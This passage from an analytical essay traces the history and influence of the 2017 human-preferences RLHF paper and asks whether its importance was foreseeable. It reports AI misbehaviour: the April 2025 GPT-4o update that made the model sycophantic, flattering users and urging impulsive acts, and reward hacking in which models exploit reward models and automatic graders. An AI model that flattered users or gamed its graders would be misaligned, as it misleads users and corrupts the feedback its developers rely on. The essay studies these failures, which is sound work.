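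After the Pong experiment, Christiano and colleagues recommended that people keep giving feedback throughout training, but this remedy has a drawback. If the reward model overrates a behaviour, the agent does it more often, so it takes up more of the data that people judge. Behaviour that the reward model underrates disappears from the data, so people never get a chance to correct the error. Casper and colleagues classed this problem as tractable, and concluded that developers should use RLHF alongside other safety measures that are unlikely to fail in the same cases.

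They also distinguished between using RLHF to study alignment and using it to align products, and said their paper dealt with the second. Christiano's defence rests mainly on the first, so he could accept nearly all of their criticisms. He might even count them as a benefit of RLHF, since researchers had learned much of this from real systems.

### Flattery and reward hacking in deployed chatbots

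In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

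OpenAI had made several changes at once, so it could not identify a single cause. One change added a reward based on users clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI thought that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, reproduced in a post on its community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

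The failure also got past OpenAI's checks. The model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went by the users' response. Two years earlier, Casper and colleagues had described how the same mistake can affect both training and evaluation when developers rely on human approval for both.

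GPT-4o's failure is evidence against relying on what users like in the moment, but it is weaker evidence against other kinds of human feedback. Thumbs-up ratings come from users judging replies addressed to them, whereas the contractors in 2017 followed written instructions and judged an agent that had no effect on them. OpenAI said a better-chosen reward had been limiting the flattery. Casper and colleagues noted that sycophancy appears in models without RLHF, and that RLHF has not cured it and sometimes makes it worse.

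Reward hacking has also persisted. Willison (2024) quoted Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who called the reward model "just a vibe check" that scores what looks good to people. Karpathy said developers can't run RLHF for long, because the language model soon learns to exploit the reward model. In games, he said, winning is an objective reward, but nobody had convincingly achieved that kind of RL on language models in an open domain. Developers now use automatic graders to train models on problems with checkable answers, and have made rapid progress on them. But a grader is a reward function that somebody wrote, so a model can exploit its gaps just as the CoastRunners boat exploited the game's points.

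### What counts as progress on alignment

The 2017 paper clearly advanced alignment if alignment includes teaching a system a goal that nobody can write down. The Hopper robot learned its backflip from comparisons alone, but people could recognise a backflip at a glance and the agent was too weak to deceive anyone deliberately.

Progress could also mean finding rewards that an RL algorithm can pursue further before its behaviour goes wrong. In the 2017 paper, agents trained on learned rewards did better in Enduro than agents trained on the true score, but failed in Pong without continuing feedback. Christiano and colleagues did not measure how much training on a learned reward it took before behaviour got worse. Stiennon and colleagues did so for summaries in 2020 and found that heavy training made the summaries worse. By this definition, the paper made a limited advance.

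The paper contains no method that would work on systems more capable than their judges. For people who count only such methods as progress on alignment, its value depends on whether debate, recursive reward modelling or something similar succeeds. Christiano thought these proposals had a good chance of working with mildly superhuman systems, but the 2017 experiments can't show whether he was right.

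By the broadest definition, the paper advanced alignment if it reduced the overall risk from AI, even after counting the harm of faster progress. A modest safety benefit would outweigh that harm if Christiano's estimate of a few days is right, but RLHF would need to have helped safety research a good deal more if Habryka's is. Neither put a figure on the benefit, so their estimates don't settle whether the paper did more good than harm.

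## Could its importance be seen in 2017?

Readers in 2017 could judge the paper by a simulated backflip, some Atari scores and two announcements. When Habryka and Christiano argued about RLHF in 2023, ChatGPT already had about 100 million monthly users. Whether readers in 2017 could have seen the paper's importance depends on which kind of importance is meant, because they could expect one kind of success without expecting the others.

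Several people came close to the most modest forecast, that other researchers would take up the method. A more specific forecast is that someone would apply it to language, and Christiano was thinking about language before the experiments began. Nobody in the table below made the boldest forecast, that companies would make the method a standard step in training the products they sell.

### What people said at the time

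The table's standard for credit is generous. "Foresaw" means someone called the outcome likely or was working towards it, "missed" means their judgement pointed the other way, and "silent" means neither applies.

| Who and when | Researchers take it up | Someone applies it to language | It becomes standard for products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's blog, probably 2015 or 2016 | Foresaw | Foresaw | Silent |
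| Christiano and colleagues, June 2017 | Foresaw | Silent | Silent |
| OpenAI, June 2017 | Foresaw | Silent | Silent |
| Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, June 2017 | Foresaw | Silent | Silent |
| Amodei in The Register, June 2017 | Silent | Foresaw | Silent |
| Wulfmeier in The Verge, June 2017 | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Patel and TechRadar, 2017 | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Engadget, July 2017 | Silent | Silent | Missed |
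| Reviewer 1, 2017 | Foresaw | Silent | Silent |
| Reviewers 2 and 3, 2017 | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Yung, November 2017 | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Krakovna, December 2017 | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| The pseudonymous donor guide, December 2017 | Foresaw | Silent | Silent |

Some of these entries are debatable. Reviewer 1 expected the paper to get a lot of attention, which is not quite the same as expecting people to use the method. But the reviewer also wrote that the quality of the reward model "seems important for extensions to other domains", so they were thinking beyond games and robots. Reviewers 2 and 3 thought the paper added little that was new, but that isn't a forecast of whether people would use it, since researchers often adopt methods that are only small advances.

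DeepMind's post mentioned natural language only as a way for people to give feedback. Jessica Yung, who presented the paper at Cambridge, imagined teaching moral values, which was more ambitious in one respect, but she did not mention text. The donor guide's author deserves credit for thinking that Christiano's wider plan could bring safety into mainstream machine learning.

Amodei came closest to forecasting commercial use when he told The Register that possible tasks included writing and tech support. But he also listed driving and organising events, so he described a wide range of possible uses without picking out the one that succeeded.

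### Christiano's plan for language

Christiano had described most of the method on his blog before anyone ran the experiments. The website Arbital, which hosted explanations of technical subjects, carried copies of his posts. In one of them, *Efficient feedback*, his running example was a system that answers questions in ordinary language.

The most common way to train such a system was to collect human answers and have it copy them. Christiano thought this threw away most of the structure of the task, because every answer that differed from the human one counted as equally wrong. It also forced the system to answer as a person would, so it would not learn to do better than people on questions that were easy for it, or to say when it didn't know something that any person would know. In a long conversation, it might also face questions unlike any in its training data, since users ask machines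 things they rarely ask one another.

Christiano proposed that people rate the answers the system actually gives, and that a second system, the evaluator, learn to predict their ratings. The evaluator would then train the question-answering system while both kept learning. The 2017 paper used the same design, with video clips in place of text. Christiano called the idea "very straightforward" in some sense, but he suspected making it work well would be "both challenging and informative". Reviewer 2 later recognized only that it was straightforward.

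In that post he had not decided between scores and comparisons. He noted that a judge may want to become stricter as the system improves, which means constantly adjusting the scores, while the question of which answer is better stays the same. Ziegler and colleagues ran into this problem in 2019, when their labellers' scores drifted as the model changed.

By the time he wrote *Optimizing with comparisons* on Arbital, Christiano had come to favour comparisons over absolute scores. When he imagined himself as the rater, he found that giving an absolute score "feels really hard". He suggested learning to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer, then using the predictor to train the system. He expected this to help most early in training, when every output would be bad, and called it the most important application of comparisons.

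His version was more general than the one the team later built. Write $C(a, a')$ for a number between $-1$ and $1$ that is positive when a person prefers output $a$ to output $a'$. If every output has a score $V(a)$, then

$$C(a,a') = V(a) - V(a')$$

and training only has to raise the score. But preferences can also go round in a circle. Suppose a judge prefers a short answer to a detailed one, a detailed answer to a funny one, and a funny answer to a short one. No set of scores fits, because the short answer would need a higher score than itself.

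Christiano proposed treating the comparison as a game between two players, each of whom chooses an answer and wins if the judge prefers it. The system would learn the minimax strategy, which does as well as possible against the best opponent. If all three preferences are equally strong, this strategy gives each kind of answer a third of the time, as in rock paper scissors. The 2017 reward model gives every clip a score, so it cannot represent circular preferences like these and would rate the three answers equally. Companies adopted the simpler 2017 method.

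Neither post carries a date, but Christiano very probably wrote both before the 2017 experiments. He treats the method as untried in both, and wrote of training with comparisons that "we could already implement it in practice". In 2023 he recalled that he had first written on the subject in 2015. He last edited the blog's index page, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, on 2 February 2016, though he could have added posts after that.

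According to the same page, a grant from the Future of Life Institute funded the blog, so an outside funder had supported Christiano's thinking before the paper existed, though not this method specifically.

These posts show foresight about language, but not about products. Christiano used question answering to explain the problem, but he suggested that researchers study it in systems that learn by imitating an expert and systems that explain their own behaviour. The index lists 41 posts, and anyone looking back from ChatGPT will pick out the two that resemble it.

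### Did researchers think human feedback was impractical?

In 2023, Christiano recalled that most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought human feedback was impractical. This recollection helps his defence of RLHF, because the 2017 result matters more if people had doubted the method beforehand. Older writing is better evidence of what researchers thought at the time.

His older writing partly supports him. In his post on efficient feedback, as it appears on Arbital, he called the expense of human interaction "a serious obstacle" to research on controlling AI. For example, many researchers wanted systems that could explain their decisions, but he knew of nobody who trained systems to do this from human judgements, and he thought cost was the main reason. The 2016 survey of safety problems that he co-wrote with Amodei discussed the same difficulty as "scalable oversight".

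By January 2017, Christiano's goal, set out in *Scalable AI control* (2017), was an aligned system "nearly as efficient" as the ordinary system it would replace. He warned that developers would have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment if it made systems much less efficient. Krakovna, in *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI*, summarized his approach in one line as using semi-supervised learning to reduce reliance on human feedback.

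So Christiano saw cost as a problem before he solved it. But this evidence comes from him, a survey he co-wrote and someone else's summary of his talk, so it can't show what most researchers believed.

Other researchers' work gives mixed evidence. *Trial without Error*, a 2017 paper by William Saunders and colleagues, also used people to oversee agents playing Atari games. They trained a program to recognise catastrophic actions and take over from the human overseer, but concluded that their approach would not scale. The groups behind TAMER and the earlier preference-based methods, however, had been collecting human judgements for years and evidently thought it practical for small tasks, and Reviewer 2 saw no major difficulty in going further.

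Reviewer 2, however, already knew that the experiments had worked, and results often look easy in hindsight. Nobody asked this reviewer in 2016 to predict whether a few hours of comparisons could train an Atari agent. Christiano's recollection is believable for the people he talked to, but there is too little independent evidence to extend it to the whole field.

### Did praise pick out the winner?

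Krakovna's conference report for the Future of Life Institute covered three other papers on value alignment, which give some idea of how well her attention to a paper predicted its success.

- *Inverse Reward Design*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is the one about imperfect reward functions. If the training environment contained no lava, a designer who hates lava and one who likes it could have written the same reward function. The agent therefore considers both possible and plays safe when it meets lava.
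- *Repeated Inverse RL*, by Kareem Amin and colleagues, has an agent do many tasks for a person whose lasting preferences, such as safety, it cannot observe. The researchers proved that the agent makes a limited number of mistakes if it chooses its own tasks. If it can't choose, there is no limit.
- *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility*, by El Mhamdi and colleagues, deals with groups of agents that people may need to stop. A self-driving car has a reason to prevent people from stopping the car in front, even if it doesn't mind being stopped itself.

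The donor guide's author also called *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a nice paper. In it, a robot that is unsure what a person wants lets the person switch it off, because pressing the switch is evidence that stopping is best. But the guide's author doubted that obedience would come as naturally to AI systems as the paper suggested.

Of these five papers, only the 2017 paper on human preferences supplied a standard step in training chatbots. Lambert's three kinds of post-training include learning from comparisons, but none involves inferring a designer's intentions from a faulty reward function or having the system reason about its off switch. Researchers still discussed some of the other papers, and Carroll's 2018 survey, for example, grouped inverse reward design with the 2017 paper. A fair comparison of the five papers' influence on research would need citation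 counts taken on the same day, with citations about chatbots separated from citations about the experiments.

Praise alone therefore did not distinguish the paper that eventually succeeded from the others. But the evidence Krakovna described for each paper offered a clue. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" was tested on Atari games and simulated robots, which were standard tests for deep RL. Inverse reward design had been tested only in toy environments, and she described the other two papers mainly through their definitions and proofs. Readers therefore had a reason to guess that other researchers would build on the method that already ran on their own benchmarks.

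Neither writer was trying to predict commercial use. If the donor guide's author had foreseen ChatGPT, he would have had to count his objection to merely local safety work against the paper. His praise suggests, if anything, that he did not foresee commercial use.

### Why one success can't measure foresight

Hindsight bias makes events seem more predictable once they have happened, and it leads people to misremember their earlier opinions as closer to the truth than they were. A statement from 2017 therefore deserves more weight than a memory from 2023, even an honest one. Christiano also recalled that his team had discussed whether later models might predict people's judgements without any new data. If they did, they anticipated something like today's AI feedback, but hindsight tends to distort memories of having been right.

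One reader skipped the paper by Christiano and colleagues at first, but thought it a big deal by January 2021. This reader's account is more trustworthy on this point because the reader admitted a mistake. Work on how to specify goals had led the reader to conclude that rewards would have to keep updating in response to people.

Even so, the reader's forecast was only partly right. Pretraining did help, as the reader had suggested, but the product the reader had in mind was AutoML, software that builds machine-learning models automatically. Non-experts would spend a few hours answering questions about their preferences instead of supplying many labelled examples. OpenAI had released GPT-3 and published its work on summaries the year before the notes were written. Yet the notes, written by an admirer of the method 22 months before ChatGPT came out, contain nothing about language models, which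 became its main use.

Hindsight also affects which statements people go looking for. The donor guide's author counted about 95 papers in 2017 that addressed the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Suppose that only one of them was going to become a standard technique, and that each reader chose a favourite at random. One reader would have about a 1 per cent chance of choosing it. With 20 readers, the chance that at least one would do so is

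$$1 - \left(\tfrac{94}{95}\right)^{20} \approx 0.19$$

and with 100 readers it is about 65 per cent. Real readers don't choose at random, of course, and a favourite with famous authors is more likely to succeed. But anyone who searches the old reviews for an admirer of the winning paper has a good chance of finding one, whether or not the admirer had any skill.

A correct forecast from someone chosen in advance would be better evidence, but a single case can't show how often that person is right. Measuring foresight would require a complete list of the papers a reader had praised and passed over, preferably with probabilities, and a check of all of them some years later. Nobody in 2017 gave a probability that the human-preferences paper would succeed, so nobody can be scored on it.

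The same problem arises in judging the people who missed the paper's importance. A reporter who called every method tested only in simulation "not widely applicable", as Engadget did with this one, would have been right most of the time.

### What a careful reader could have seen

The evidence available in 2017 was enough to show how much human effort the method saved. An Atari agent trained for 50 million time steps, and a clip of 25 steps lasted between one and two seconds, so a person would have needed roughly 560 to 1,100 hours to watch the whole run at that speed. The judges spent about five hours. Reporters treated those five hours as a drawback, but the saving of several hundred hours was more striking.

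Readers could see just as easily that the system had a learned goal distinct from its skill at pursuing it. OpenAI published animations of its agents playing Atari games, with a bar beside the picture showing the reward model's prediction of how much a person would approve of what the agent was doing. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the reward model had learned to assign reward to oxygen.

This separation, on which Leike and colleagues based their 2018 research plan, lets a developer replace one part and keep the other. Christiano and colleagues wrote that any suitable RL algorithm could learn from the rewards the reward model supplied. They added in a footnote that in other settings the reward could depend on a whole sequence of observations and be modeled with a recurrent neural network. A reward model for text also scores a whole sequence, since it has to read the full answer first. Nothing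 in the design ruled out using the method on language, although the paper did not suggest it.

The plan to apply the method to language was harder to find. The paper's only hints were two references to earlier work on dialogue and language games. Readers of Christiano's blog knew much more, and readers of The Register had seen Amodei's remark about writing and tech support. In 2017 it would have been reasonable to expect the team to try language next, and Christiano soon did, with a prototype that failed.

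Nobody in 2017 could see a language model good enough to benefit from human feedback, because the transformer was new and OpenAI had not yet shown what a pretrained one could do. Even Christiano, who knew both the method and the plan, was too optimistic about the timing.

However, he had been looking for something like pretraining. He proposed semi-supervised learning as a way to reduce the need for human labels in his blog post and his January 2017 slides, as did Amodei in an interview with The Register. Pretraining on unlabelled text fits that description. In 2017 the researchers could say what kind of help the method needed, but they could not have known that training a model to predict the next word would provide so much of it.
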